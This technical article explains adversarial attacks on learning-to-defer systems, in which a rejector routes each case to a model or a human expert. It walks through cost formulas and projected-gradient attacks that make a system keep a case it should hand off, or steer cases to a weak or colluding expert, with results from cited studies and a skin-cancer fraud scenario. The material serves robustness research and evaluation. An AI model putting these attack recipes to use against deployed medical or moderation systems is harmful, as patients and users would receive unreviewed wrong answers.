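# Adversarial attacks on learning-to-defer systems and defences against them

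## How a system decides to hand off a case, and how inputs are attacked

Learning to defer means training a system to decide, for each case, whether to answer it or pass it to an expert, which may be a person or another model, usually a larger and slower one. It suits tasks where a model does well on most cases but badly on some, such as reading medical images, moderating online content, or answering queries with a small language model that can call on a bigger one. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the system answer wrongly, keep a case it should have handed off, or send experts cases they didn't need to see.

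A clinic might use a model to label photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless mole, with a dermatologist reviewing the images the model passes on. One patient has an amelanotic melanoma, a form with little or no pigment, which the model recognises poorly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, uses this type of lesion to illustrate that a model should pass cases it handles poorly to a doctor, who can run further tests. If the clinic's system does this, it will send the image to the dermatologist. But someone with access to the file could change its pixels by amounts too small to see, altering the system's internal scores so that it labels the lesion a harmless mole and doesn't pass the image to the dermatologist.

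### The cost of whoever answers

The system's own model is called the predictor. The predictor and the experts are the agents, any of which may receive a case. A function called the rejector, or deferral rule, scores every agent for each case and sends the case to the agent with the highest score. "Rejector" is the standard name, although the function can also keep a case by assigning it to the predictor.

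Each agent has a cost. The predictor's cost is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For an expert the usual form, which Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, set out in 2023, is

c_j = α_j · 1[expert j is wrong] + β_j

where the bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. The weight α_j is normally 1. The term β_j is the consultation cost: the fee, time or computing power that the expert uses up, right or wrong. The deferral loss is then the cost of the one agent who receives the case:

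deferral loss = Σ_j c_j · 1[the case goes to agent j]

with the sum running over the predictor (agent 0) and all the experts.

Suppose the clinic has two experts, a general practitioner with a consultation cost of 0.05 and a dermatologist with a consultation cost of 0.125. Both figures come from a skin-image experiment by Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*; the rest of the example is invented. The lesion is a melanoma. The predictor would call it a mole, at a cost of 1. The general practitioner would make the same mistake, at a cost of 1.05, and the dermatologist would get it right, at a cost of 0.125. If the rejector scores the predictor 0.8, the general practitioner 0.3 and the dermatologist 1.4, the image goes to the dermatologist and the loss is 0.125. An attack that raises the predictor's score from 0.8 to 1.5 sends the image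 to the predictor instead and raises the loss to 1, without changing the competence of the predictor or either expert.

The true label is unknown when the image arrives, so the best a rejector can do is compare expected costs. If, on images like this one, the predictor is right 70% of the time, the general practitioner 75% and the dermatologist 90%, the expected costs are 0.30 for the predictor, 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for the general practitioner, and 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.225 for the dermatologist, so the dermatologist should get the case. Keeping it would have a lower expected cost only if the predictor were right more than 77.5% of the time. For a single expert with no consultation cost, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the ideal system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the predictor's best guess.

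All of this treats an expert's accuracy and cost as fixed, but for human experts both vary. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most work in the field assumes fixed reliability, although people tire and carry biases from case to case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly points out that when reviewers are few, the cost of one more deferral depends on how many cases are already waiting. An attacker who can influence how many cases reach the experts can therefore influence the costs, a possibility the formula above leaves out.

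### How this differs from merely declining to answer

Models that may decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. In rejection learning, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work around 1970, every refusal carries a fixed penalty c, and the best policy is to answer only when the model's confidence is at least 1 − c. A selective classifier may also decline to answer, but its designer usually limits how often it declines instead of penalising each refusal. Neither approach models who handles the cases that the system declines.

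Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert has the same loss on every example. In the clinic example, if the dermatologist's expected loss were 0.225 on every image, a fixed rejection penalty of c = 0.225 would give the same 77.5% threshold, and the two approaches would always make the same decision. But if the dermatologist is right on only 60% of amelanotic melanomas, the expected loss from deferring one rises to 0.40 + 0.125 = 0.525. Leaving the general practitioner aside, the deferral system should then keep the image even though the predictor is right only 70% of the time. The system with the fixed penalty still declines to predict and sends the patient to the dermatologist, who is less accurate on these cases.

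Older systems often hand off a case when the predictor's confidence falls below a threshold. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, a 2025 paper on deferring parts of a sequence, contrasts these confidence-based methods with model-based ones, in which the rejector is itself a trained model. An attacker facing a confidence threshold has only the confidence score to push up or down. When a learned rule ranks several experts, the attacker can change the ranking, and may care a good deal about which expert comes first.

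### Training the parts together or one after the other

A one-stage system trains its predictor and its deferral rule, or rejector, together. Mozannar and Sontag did this for classification by treating deferral as one more class. A network that sorts images into K classes gets an additional output for "defer". If that output is the highest, the system hands off the case; otherwise it predicts the class with the highest output. With J experts there are J additional outputs. The skin-image experiment by Montreuil and colleagues had seven classes and three simulated experts, so its network had ten outputs. When the system predicts a number, such as a price, the predictor and the rejector are separate functions, but training still adjusts both at once.

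The argument for joint training is that the predictor can specialise in cases the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases and a classifier limited to a straight boundary. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither. Trained jointly, it can ignore the larger group, which the expert handles, and fit the smaller one well.

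Against this stands the price of training. A two-stage system takes its predictor and experts as given and trains only the rejector. Mao and colleagues proposed the design because organisations often already have a predictor, such as a large language model, and retraining it alongside a deferral rule could take weeks or months. In the later formulation by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), the finished predictor simply joins the list of experts, and the rejector picks one name from the list. (Madras and colleagues also wrote of "two stages", but they meant the order of decisions, model first and human second. Their training was joint.)

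In one-stage classification, the same network produces the answer and the hand-off, so a single change to the image can corrupt both. For two-stage systems, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the rejector, arguing that each agent's owner can harden it separately beforehand. Their analysis therefore assumes that the perturbation does not change the agents' answers. This is plausible for a dermatologist looking at a change too small to see, but it is a stronger assumption for a predictor that reads the same altered file.

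### Surrogate losses

Neither design can train on the deferral loss directly. The loss stays flat while the scores drift and jumps when a different agent takes the lead, so almost everywhere it has no slope to tell a training algorithm which way to adjust. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the stepped one. The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag built for a single expert converts the network's scores into shares that add up to 1, one share for each class and one for deferring, and is

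surrogate = −log(share of the true class) − 1[the expert is right] · log(share of deferring)

The first term rewards a large share for the correct answer. The second, which applies only to training cases that the expert got right, rewards a large share for deferring. If q is the probability that the expert is right, the surrogate is lowest when each class's share is its probability divided by 1 + q and the share for deferring is q / (1 + q). If the most likely class has a probability of 70% and the expert is right 90% of the time, these shares are 0.37 and 0.47, so the system correctly defers. A surrogate whose minimum always leads to the right decision is called consistent. Attackers face the same flat steps when they search for a harmful change, and the untargeted attacks in both Montreuil studies use the same remedy by increasing a surrogate.

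### How an attacker changes an input

An unlimited attacker could replace the photograph with a different one, so research on these attacks sets a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Formally, the altered input x′ must lie in a ball around the original x,

B_p(x, γ) = all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ γ

where γ is the budget and the norm p says how to measure distance. Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, no single pixel may move by more than γ, though all of them may move at once. Under the ordinary Euclidean norm, ℓ2, the budget applies to the change taken as a whole, and the attacker may spend most of it on a few pixels. The skin-image experiment by Montreuil, Yu and colleagues used a budget of 0.03137, which is 8/255. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, that amounts to eight levels.

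Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for a damaging change inside the ball. The attacker first chooses an objective, such as a high loss or a high score for one particular agent. The method then estimates how each pixel affects that objective and moves all the pixels a small step toward it. If the step leaves the ball, the method moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. It repeats these steps a set number of times. With a different objective, the same search that makes a classifier mislabel an image can make a rejector keep it.

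How well the search works depends on what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, while gray-box attackers fall between the two. A black-box attacker can still build a substitute model and attack that, and the altered images often work on the real system too. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, used mainly to study the worst case. It is even stronger with deferral, because the untargeted attack in the two-stage study weights each agent using the true label and the answers every expert would have given, and few outsiders could know what a particular dermatologist would say.

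Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested these attacks on a melanoma classifier with no deferral rule. It was right on 87.6% of unaltered images. A white-box attack, using projected gradient descent with full access to the model and a budget of 0.02 in the maximum norm, reduced accuracy to 0%. A black-box attack, using changes computed on a separately trained model of the same architecture, reduced it to 37.9%. People could not see the alterations. The classifier's average confidence was 94.1% on clean images, 100.0% under the white-box attack and 92.0% under the black-box attack. A rule that hands off low-confidence cases would therefore have left practically every image from the white-box attack to the classifier, which mislabelled all of them. A separately trained rejector is a different function, and we cannot tell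 from these results whether the same alterations would have fooled it too.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use these methods. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that passes web pages it is unsure about to security analysts, making it a simple, confidence-based hand-off system. Among 4,600 of these uncertain pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to evade detection by cropping, masking and blurring parts of images, with no sign of gradient-based search. The count excludes any manipulated pages that the detector confidently classed as safe, which is presumably the result the attackers wanted.

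### The four outcomes, and the moves between them

Every case ends in one of four ways. In the losses below, α = 1 and β is the consultation cost of the expert who receives the case.

| Outcome | Deferral loss | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and right | 0 | The model labels the lesion correctly |
| Kept and wrong | 1 | The model mislabels it and no doctor looks |
| Deferred and right | β | A doctor labels it correctly |
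| Deferred and wrong | 1 + β | A doctor looks and mislabels it |

An attack moves a case from one row to another. In the opening example, the case moves from deferred and right to kept and wrong, which raises the loss from 0.125 to 1 and produces a kept error, a wrong answer that no expert has reviewed. An attacker who wants a particular false answer to stand has reason to seek this move. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that requires a model to confirm from the image that skin surgery is necessary, and a dishonest dermatologist, paid by the procedure, who alters borderline images so that the model always confirms the need for surgery. If the insurer's system could also refer doubtful images to a human reviewer, the alteration would have to both secure the wrong answer and prevent the referral. For images that the system would have kept anyway, the dermatologist needs only a move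 from kept and right to kept and wrong, which is the same as an attack on an ordinary classifier.

Some attacks redirect a case from one expert to another. Sending the melanoma to the general practitioner instead of the dermatologist raises the loss from 0.125 to 1.05. This is slightly worse than if the system had kept the case and got it wrong, because the clinic also pays for a consultation that gives the wrong answer. An attacker who knows which expert is weak on which cases can aim for this. The attack would also be harder to spot afterwards, since the clinic would have a record of a qualified person examining the image.

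An attacker can also gain by moving a case from kept and right to deferred and right, even though the patient gets a correct answer either way and the loss rises only by β. Montreuil and colleagues, in the two-stage study, describe an attacker with a partner among the experts in a system that pays per query, so that each diverted case earns the partner a fee. Another attacker may want to flood the experts with easy cases so that the difficult ones wait. This falls under what NIST calls an availability breakdown, interference with other users' timely access to a service, whereas forcing wrong answers is an integrity violation. Attacked accuracy, the share of perturbed cases that the whole system gets right, captures neither the fee nor the delay. A system that defers every case to a competent dermatologist scores very well on that measure, and only the consultation costs in the deferral loss,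 or a count of which cases went to whom, would reveal the attack.

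## Attacks on the rule that assigns cases

In their two-stage study, Montreuil and colleagues attacked only the rejector, the one part of a two-stage system that has to process every case. They define an untargeted attack, meant to raise the system's loss whichever agent receives the case, and a targeted attack, meant to send the case to an agent the attacker chooses. Both attacks use projected gradient descent.

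### Only the rejector is fooled

Montreuil and colleagues assume that only the rejector reads the altered input x′. In the clinic, this would be true if someone tampered with the rejector's copy of the photograph while the predictor and the doctors worked from the untouched file. They argue that owners can harden their agents beforehand, and point out that the rejector works live, as the first layer every query meets. They also argue that testing the agents one at a time amounts to picking the most robust one, which is a different problem from making the whole system robust.

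This assumption limits what an attacker can achieve, because the agents' answers to a case are fixed and the attacker can only influence which of them the system uses. If every agent would label the lesion correctly, no perturbation can produce a wrong label, although it may produce an unnecessary fee. If every agent would label it incorrectly, the attack cannot reduce accuracy. All the lost accuracy therefore comes from cases on which some agents are right and others wrong, which are also the only cases on which deferral can improve accuracy. If the perturbation also misled the predictor, the harm could be greater than the study measured.

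### The untargeted attack

To build the surrogate that this attack increases, Montreuil and colleagues start by writing the deferral loss in another form. Let τ_j be the total cost of all the agents except agent j. With J experts,

deferral loss = Σ_j τ_j · 1[the case does not go to agent j] − (J − 1) · Σ_j c_j

The last term is the same wherever the case goes, so only the first matters to an attacker. In the clinic example, the costs are 1 for the predictor, 1.05 for the general practitioner and 0.125 for the dermatologist, a total of 2.175. The weights τ are then 1.175 for the predictor, 1.125 for the general practitioner and 2.05 for the dermatologist. Sending the image to the dermatologist gives a loss of 1.175 + 1.125 − 2.175 = 0.125, the same as before. The agent with the lowest cost always has the largest weight, so the penalty is largest when the case does not go to that agent.

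The next step is to turn the rejector's scores into shares, as Mozannar and Sontag did, and to replace the yes-or-no bracket for agent j with −log(share of agent j), which is close to zero when the agent has nearly the whole share and grows without limit as the share shrinks. This is the version that Montreuil and colleagues used in their experiments, one of a family of similar losses. The untargeted attack is then

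x′ = the input in B_p(x, γ) with the largest value of Σ_j τ_j · (−log share of agent j)

Training adjusts an undefended rejector's parameters to make this sum small on clean inputs, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to make the sum large.

The sum is only a stand-in for the loss, and maximising it can favour a change that does no harm. With the rejector's original scores of 0.8 for the predictor, 0.3 for the general practitioner and 1.4 for the dermatologist, the sum is 4.69. Raising the predictor's score by 0.7, to 1.5, increases the sum to 5.00 and sends the image to the predictor, which mislabels it. Lowering the general practitioner's score by 0.7, to −0.4, increases the sum slightly more, to 5.07, but the image still goes to the dermatologist. An attacker maximising the sum would therefore prefer the harmless change. This happens because every agent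 with a positive weight contributes to the sum, including agents who would have answered wrongly, so the attack can increase the sum by lowering the score of an agent who would not have received the case anyway.

### The targeted attack

For a chosen agent t, the targeted attack is

x′ = the input in B_p(x, γ) with the smallest value of τ_t · (−log share of agent t)

Minimising −log(share) increases the share, so the search raises the target's score relative to the others. An attacker can make the system keep the case by targeting the predictor, or hand it to a particular expert by targeting that expert, as the dishonest partner in the pay-per-query example would want.

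The weight τ_t stays constant while the input changes, so as long as it is positive, it doesn't affect which input is best and the attacker can leave it out. A targeted attack therefore doesn't need the true label or knowledge of what the experts would say about this case, unlike the untargeted attack. It needs access to the rejector and a reason to prefer one agent. If the aim is to cause errors, knowing that one expert is generally poor is reason enough.

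The exception is when every agent other than the target has a cost of zero. Then τ_t is zero too, so the objective as written is flat and gives the search no direction, and the case probably stays with the same agent. An attacker could avoid this by dropping the weight, but the flat objective may have affected one of the results below.

### How a small budget moves a score

A change of eight brightness levels out of 256 is hard to see in any one pixel, yet it can be enough to reverse a decision, because the changes add up. Take an invented rejector with a single expert, and let the score gap be the predictor's score minus the expert's. The system keeps the case if the gap is positive and defers if it is negative. Suppose the gap is a weighted sum of the pixels of a 28 × 28 greyscale image, plus a constant:

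gap(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_784·x_784 + b

On the clean image the gap is −0.40, so the system defers. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.02, and the budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, with brightness running from 0 to 1. To raise the gap as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by the full budget and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. The total shift is

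(8/255) × 784 × 0.02 ≈ 0.49

and the gap goes from −0.40 to about +0.09. The system now keeps the case. (This supposes that no pixel is already so dark or so bright that it can't move by the full amount.) Each pixel contributes only about 0.0006 on average, and a budget of seven brightness levels would also have been enough.

Random noise of the same size would almost never do this, because if each pixel moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights all of size 0.02, the typical shift would be about 0.018, less than a twentieth of what the attacker needs. A system can therefore handle grainy or badly compressed photographs well and still be easy to attack.

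The largest possible shift also grows with the number of inputs. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and at the same average weight the largest possible shift would be 1.93 instead of 0.49. A record with eight numbers would allow a shift of only 0.005. Real rejectors are usually neural networks, whose response to a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so the attacker can't read the best change directly from the weights. Projected gradient descent instead recalculates the slope at every step, in effect treating the network as linear for one small move at a time.

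### Results on image classification

The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The predictor was a small image network that classified 61.0% of the validation images correctly, and the rejector was another network of the same design. Montreuil and colleagues simulated three experts, assigning 58 categories to expert 1, 47 to expert 2 and only five to expert 3, with some overlap. Each expert had a 94% chance of being right on its assigned categories and guessed at random on the others. The third expert was deliberately weak, and the study assumes that the attacker knows this. There was no penalty for consulting an expert.

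The undefended rejector was trained with Mao and colleagues' two-stage method from 2023. To train its defence, the study used perturbations from a 40-step search with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm and a step size of one fortieth of the budget. It doesn't list separate settings for the test attacks, which presumably used the same ones. The results are averages over four runs, which varied by less than half a percentage point.

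| Condition | Accuracy of the undefended system | Accuracy of the target agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | – |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | – |
| Steered to the predictor | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Steered to expert 1 | 54.4% | 53.9% |
| Steered to expert 2 | 45.4% | 45.1% |
| Steered to expert 3 | 13.4% | 5.8% |

If an attacker sends every image to one agent, and that agent answers as it would on clean images, the system's accuracy equals the agent's own. For the predictor and the first two experts, the two figures differ by half a point or less. The study doesn't report how many images each agent received, but such a close match for three different agents strongly suggests that nearly all the images went to the agent the attacker chose.

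When the attacker forces the system to keep its cases instead of deferring them, accuracy falls by 11.7 points, from 72.8% to 61.1%. Deferral had added 11.8 points to the predictor's 61.0%, so the attack removes almost all the benefit of having experts. The study assumes that the predictor still receives the clean image, so the attack can't lower accuracy any further. Users may still believe that an expert is seeing the difficult cases.

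Steering images to expert 1 lowers accuracy by 18.4 points, even though expert 1 is reasonably useful to the system. It does well on its own categories, and a good rejector sends it images from those. The attack also sends it images from the other 42 categories, where it can only guess. An attacker who only wanted to earn fees for a partner would still cause this drop in accuracy, apart from any effect on the expert's workload.

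The attack that steered images to expert 3 was less complete. Expert 3 alone would have been right on 5.8% of the images, and the system under attack was right on 13.4%, so at least 7.6% of the images must have gone to other agents. Perhaps the rejector had learned to score expert 3 so low that the budget was sometimes too small to redirect an image. The weight in the targeted formula may also be responsible. When the predictor and the first two experts are all right about an image, τ for expert 3 is zero and the search has no guidance. This can't happen often for the other targets, because expert 3 would have to be right. If the experimenters ran the formula as written, some images would have stayed with an agent who answered them correctly, and an attacker who left out the weight could have pushed accuracy lower.

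The untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 17.2%, far below the roughly 41.5% expected from assigning images to the four agents at random, which is the average of their separate accuracies. The attack usually sent an image to an agent who would get it wrong. It still did less harm than steering every image to expert 3, even though the untargeted attacker knew the true labels and all the experts' answers.

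The untargeted figure is therefore not a true worst case. Assuming both attacks used the same settings, the perturbations that sent images to expert 3 were within the same budget, so a perfect search for the highest deferral loss would have done at least as well. A simple improvement would be to try all four targeted attacks on each image and use any that produced a wrong answer. Accuracy under that attack could not exceed 13.4%. If steering always worked, accuracy could not exceed 5.8%, because the system would be correct only on images that all four agents get right. The harmless change in the clinic example shows one way the untargeted search could fall short. When only expert 1 is right, its weight is 3 and each other agent's weight is 2, so much of the sum rewards lowering the scores of agents that would have given the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

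### House prices and object detection

The study ran the same attacks on two other tasks. The first was predicting median house prices in California. The three experts were small neural networks trained on the south, the centre and the north of the state, and the predictor was a network trained on the whole state. Performance was measured by root mean square error, where lower is better. The second task was finding and labelling objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard test collection. Expert 1 was trained only on pictures with animals and expert 2 only on pictures with vehicles. Performance was measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places.

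In the table, the figure in brackets is the target agent's own result.

| Condition | House prices: error (lower is better) | Object detection: precision (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 44.4 |
| Untargeted attack | 0.29 | 9.7 |
| Steered to the predictor | 0.19 (0.27) | 39.5 (39.5) |
| Steered to expert 1 | 0.40 (1.23) | 17.4 (17.2) |
| Steered to expert 2 | 0.21 (1.85) | 20.4 (20.0) |
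| Steered to expert 3 | 0.41 (0.91) | – |

The results for object detection are similar to those for image classification. An attack that steers images to a chosen agent brings the system's precision within half a point of that agent's own. An attack that forces the system to keep every image removes the 4.9 points that deferral had added.

Here the untargeted attack reduces precision to 9.7, well below the 17.2 of the weakest agent, so it does more damage than sending every image to any one agent. This is probably because the two experts fail on different images. An attacker who chooses separately for each image can send animals to the vehicle expert and vehicles to the animal expert, which an attack with a fixed target cannot do. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, one expert was wrong about almost everything, so there was little to gain from choosing image by image. Anyone testing a deferral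 system should therefore run both the targeted and untargeted attacks, because which does more damage depends on how the experts' errors are distributed.

On house prices, steering was far from complete. When the attacker steered cases toward expert 2, whose own error is 1.85, the system's error rose only to 0.21. Diverting fewer than one in a hundred cases would explain that rise if expert 2's errors on them were typical. The true number could be higher, because the cases that were easiest to divert may have been near the region expert 2 knows, where its predictions are better. Steering cases to the predictor raised the error only from 0.17 to 0.19, while complete success would have raised it to 0.27.

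An attacker can do less with a small budget on this task, because a house-price record contains only a handful of numbers and far fewer small changes can add up than in a photograph. The experts also divide the state by latitude, so if a rejector has learned this division, its choice of expert should be difficult to change except near the boundaries. The budget was set differently, at a quarter of the variance of the input features, and the search took ten steps, again judging by the settings for the defence's training. Such a budget is also harder to interpret in practice. It keeps changes to a photograph too small to notice, but even a small change to a property record is a falsified figure that someone could check against another source.

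Attacks aimed at experts 1 and 3 still each raised the error to more than twice the clean value. The untargeted attack produced a lower error, 0.29, but that figure is much less certain. The study gives its spread as ±0.3 in both the main text and the appendix, while no other spread for this task is above 0.05. Either ±0.3 is a misprint for a smaller number or the attack's effect varied widely between runs.

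All of these systems had rejectors trained only on clean inputs. In the same study, Montreuil and colleagues propose a defence that recovers much of the lost performance. In their one-stage study, they extend the attacks to jointly trained systems, where the predictor can no longer be assumed to answer from the clean image.

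## Attacks that make a system keep a case and answer it wrongly

A one-stage classifier uses the same network to label an image and to decide whether to defer it. A single perturbation can therefore stop the system from deferring an image and make it give the wrong label, even if it would have labelled the original image correctly.

### The wrong class has two rivals

The classifier that Montreuil and colleagues attacked in their one-stage study gives a score to each of K classes and J experts, and the system predicts the class or defers to the expert with the highest score. The first row below shows hypothetical scores for a photograph of a melanoma at a clinic with two classes and one dermatologist. The other rows show what happens if an attacker shifts those scores.

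| Change to the scores | "Melanoma" | "Mole" | "Defer" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Deferred |
| "Mole" rises by 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Still deferred |
| "Defer" falls by 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Kept and right |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Kept and wrong |

If the classifier had no option to defer, raising "mole" by 0.5 would have been enough. Here a kept error requires

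score of the wrong class > the larger of (score of the right class, score of deferring)

On the clean image, "mole" is 0.4 behind "melanoma" but 0.9 behind "defer", so the option to defer more than doubles the gap that the attacker has to close. The option adds this protection only on cases the system was going to defer. Where the right class already leads, the deferral score is lower than that class's score, and the attack is usually about as easy as on an ordinary classifier. The attacker also has to close both gaps with one perturbation, which may be harder than closing each separately because the two requirements may conflict. Changes that make a lesion look more like a mole could also make the image look more unusual, and so raise the deferral score.

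The attacker doesn't need a separate objective for each rival. When a search increases the logarithm of the share of "mole", the benefit of lowering a rival's score is proportional to that rival's share. The clean scores correspond to shares of 0.30 for "melanoma", 0.20 for "mole" and 0.50 for "defer". Lowering "defer" therefore helps most at first, but as its share shrinks, lowering "melanoma" becomes more useful. With seven classes and three experts, as in the skin-image experiment, the score of a chosen wrong class has to exceed nine others. But an attacker who only needs the system to keep the case and answer it wrongly can choose among six wrong classes.

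### Untargeted and targeted attacks on one-stage systems

In the untargeted attack, Montreuil and colleagues increase the surrogate loss that trains the system. In its logistic form, which extends Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate to several experts with different costs, the attack is

x′ = the input in B_p(x, γ) with the largest value of −log(share of the true class) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · (−log share of expert j)

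Consultation costs are small in these experiments, so the weight 1 − c_j is close to 1 for an expert who is right and close to 0 for one who is wrong. Increasing the sum shifts shares from the true class and every expert who would have answered correctly to the wrong classes and the experts who would make a mistake. The attack may therefore end in a kept error or a bad deferral, depending on which the search reaches. If the clinic's only dermatologist would be right, "mole" is the only harmful outcome available, so the untargeted attack is in effect an attempt to cause a kept error.

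The targeted attack is simpler:

x′ = the input in B_p(x, γ) with the smallest value of −log(share of ν)

where the target ν can be any class or any expert. Unlike the two-stage version, this formula has no weight that could fall to zero and leave the search without a direction. To cause a kept error, the attacker picks a wrong class as the target, which requires knowing one wrong label but nothing about the experts' answers. The dishonest dermatologist who wants every image to confirm the need for surgery would use this attack, since a high enough score for that label also prevents a referral.

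When the system predicts a number, its predictor and rejector both read the altered input. The untargeted objective then includes the predictor's error on that input, so the search can improve it by worsening the prediction as well as by changing who answers. The targeted objective involves only the rejector. Choosing the predictor as the target makes the system keep the case, but any damage to the prediction is a side effect.

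### What undefended systems lost

Montreuil and colleagues tested both attacks on one-stage systems trained only on clean inputs. For the targeted attack, they chose the target at random. Of the four datasets, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, DermaMNIST contains images of seven kinds of skin lesion, and the other two describe American communities and an insurance company's customers. The budget for images was 8/255.

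| Task | No attack | Untargeted attack | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 82.67% | 27.47% | 19.80% |
| DermaMNIST, accuracy | 83.39% | 30.82% | 27.08% |
| Communities and Crime, error | 9.96 | 18.08 | 56.74 |
| COIL 2000 (insurance), error | 7.02 | 11.61 | 8.31 |

These figures don't separate kept errors from bad deferrals, and the appendix adds only the experts' own results, but a rough estimate of the split is possible for the random targets. The CIFAR-10 system had 13 outputs, ten for classes and three for experts, who were right on about 37% of images. If the experimenters drew targets evenly and the attack always reached them, the target would be the true class one time in 13 and an expert three times in 13. Accuracy would then be 1/13 + (3/13 × 0.37), or about 16%. The measured accuracy was 19.8%, which is close enough to suggest that most attacks reached their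 targets. Under the same assumptions, 69% of all images would have become kept errors and about 14% bad deferrals. The same calculation for DermaMNIST gives an accuracy of 23%, against a measured 27%, with 60% kept errors and 17% bad deferrals.

Most targets were wrong classes, so this split mainly reflects the random draw. It also shows that a small perturbation can usually meet both requirements at once, because a targeted attack on a wrong class succeeds only if that class outscores the true class and every expert. An attacker who always chose a wrong class would probably reduce accuracy to well below 19.8%, since some of the random targets were the true class or an expert who happened to be right. No comparable estimate is possible for the untargeted attack. It did less damage than random targets on both image sets, even though it used the true labels, so its figures are again not a worst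 case.

The damage on the two tasks with numerical answers seems to have come from different failures. The appendix gives the three experts' errors on Communities and Crime as 0.54, 1.14 and 1.56, which are presumably 54, 114 and 156 on the scale the table uses for the system's errors. A good system should therefore keep nearly every case. Three of the four possible targets were experts, so the rise in the system's error to 56.74 almost certainly came from bad deferrals.

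On the insurance data, three of the four experts have errors between 7.4 and 7.5 on the same scale, so it hardly matters which of them answers. The appendix lists the fourth at 0.831, or 83.1. If one case in five had gone to an expert that poor, the system's error would have been about 38 instead of 8.31, so the entry may be a misprint for 0.0831. The untargeted attack did more harm here than random targets, perhaps because it also worsened the predictor's own answers. Some of that harm would then come from wrong answers on cases the system kept, although an attack that picked the worst expert for each customer could have a similar effect. The budgets were 0.5 for the community data and 2 for the insurance data. If the features had a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a budget of 2 allows large changes.

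### Measuring kept errors directly

Researchers who study selective classifiers do count kept errors, because every wrong answer such a classifier gives is a kept error. It is harder to decide how to count rejections. One common measure counts every rejection as a mistake, while another never penalizes rejecting an altered input. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* how the second measure can mislead. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one earlier method scored 75.5% on this measure against changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Yet changes of 0.02 or less were enough to make it reject 99.3% of the test images.

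Their alternative, the total robust loss, charges for rejections according to the size of the change. For each image the attacker looks for the costliest outcome within the budget γ:

total robust loss = average over images of the largest value, for x′ within γ, of
- 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and answers wrongly
- ℓ(r) if it rejects x′, where r is the distance from x to x′
- 0 if it accepts x′ and answers correctly

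The function ℓ never increases with distance, because a classifier should still answer a barely altered image correctly, whereas rejection may be the best option for a heavily altered one. One version that Chen and colleagues tested is a ramp, ℓ(r) = 1 − r/γ. The example below applies it to four invented images with a budget of eight brightness levels.

| Image | Smallest change that causes a rejection | Smallest change that causes a kept error | Loss |
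|---|---|---|---|
| A | None within budget | None within budget | 0 |
| B | 6 levels | None within budget | 0.25 |
| C | 2 levels | None within budget | 0.75 |
| D | 4 levels | 7 levels | 1 |

The total robust loss is the average, 0.5. Rejecting image D would have given a loss of 0.5, but the attacker gets a higher loss by making the system keep the image and answer wrongly.

Since users will disagree about how heavily to penalize a rejection, Chen and colleagues also define a curve of robust error that doesn't depend on ℓ. For each fraction s between 0 and 1, R(s) is the share of images on which the attacker can cause either a rejection with a change of at most s·γ or a kept error with a change of at most γ. In the example, R(s) is 25% up to s = 0.25 (image D), then 50% up to s = 0.75 (C and D), and 75% after that (B, C and D). R(0) counts kept errors and any images that the classifier rejects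 without an attack, and the rise from there counts the additional rejections. Chen and colleagues proved that, if ℓ falls from 1 at no change to 0 at the full budget, the total robust loss is a weighted average of this curve. For the ramp, it is the area under the curve, which in the example is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5.

The deferral loss has no equivalent of ℓ, since it includes the expert's fee and mistakes regardless of the size of the alteration. The total robust loss, in turn, does not account for who answers after a rejection. But R(0) could easily be applied to a deferral system, and it would supply the count of errors on kept cases that the one-stage study lacks.

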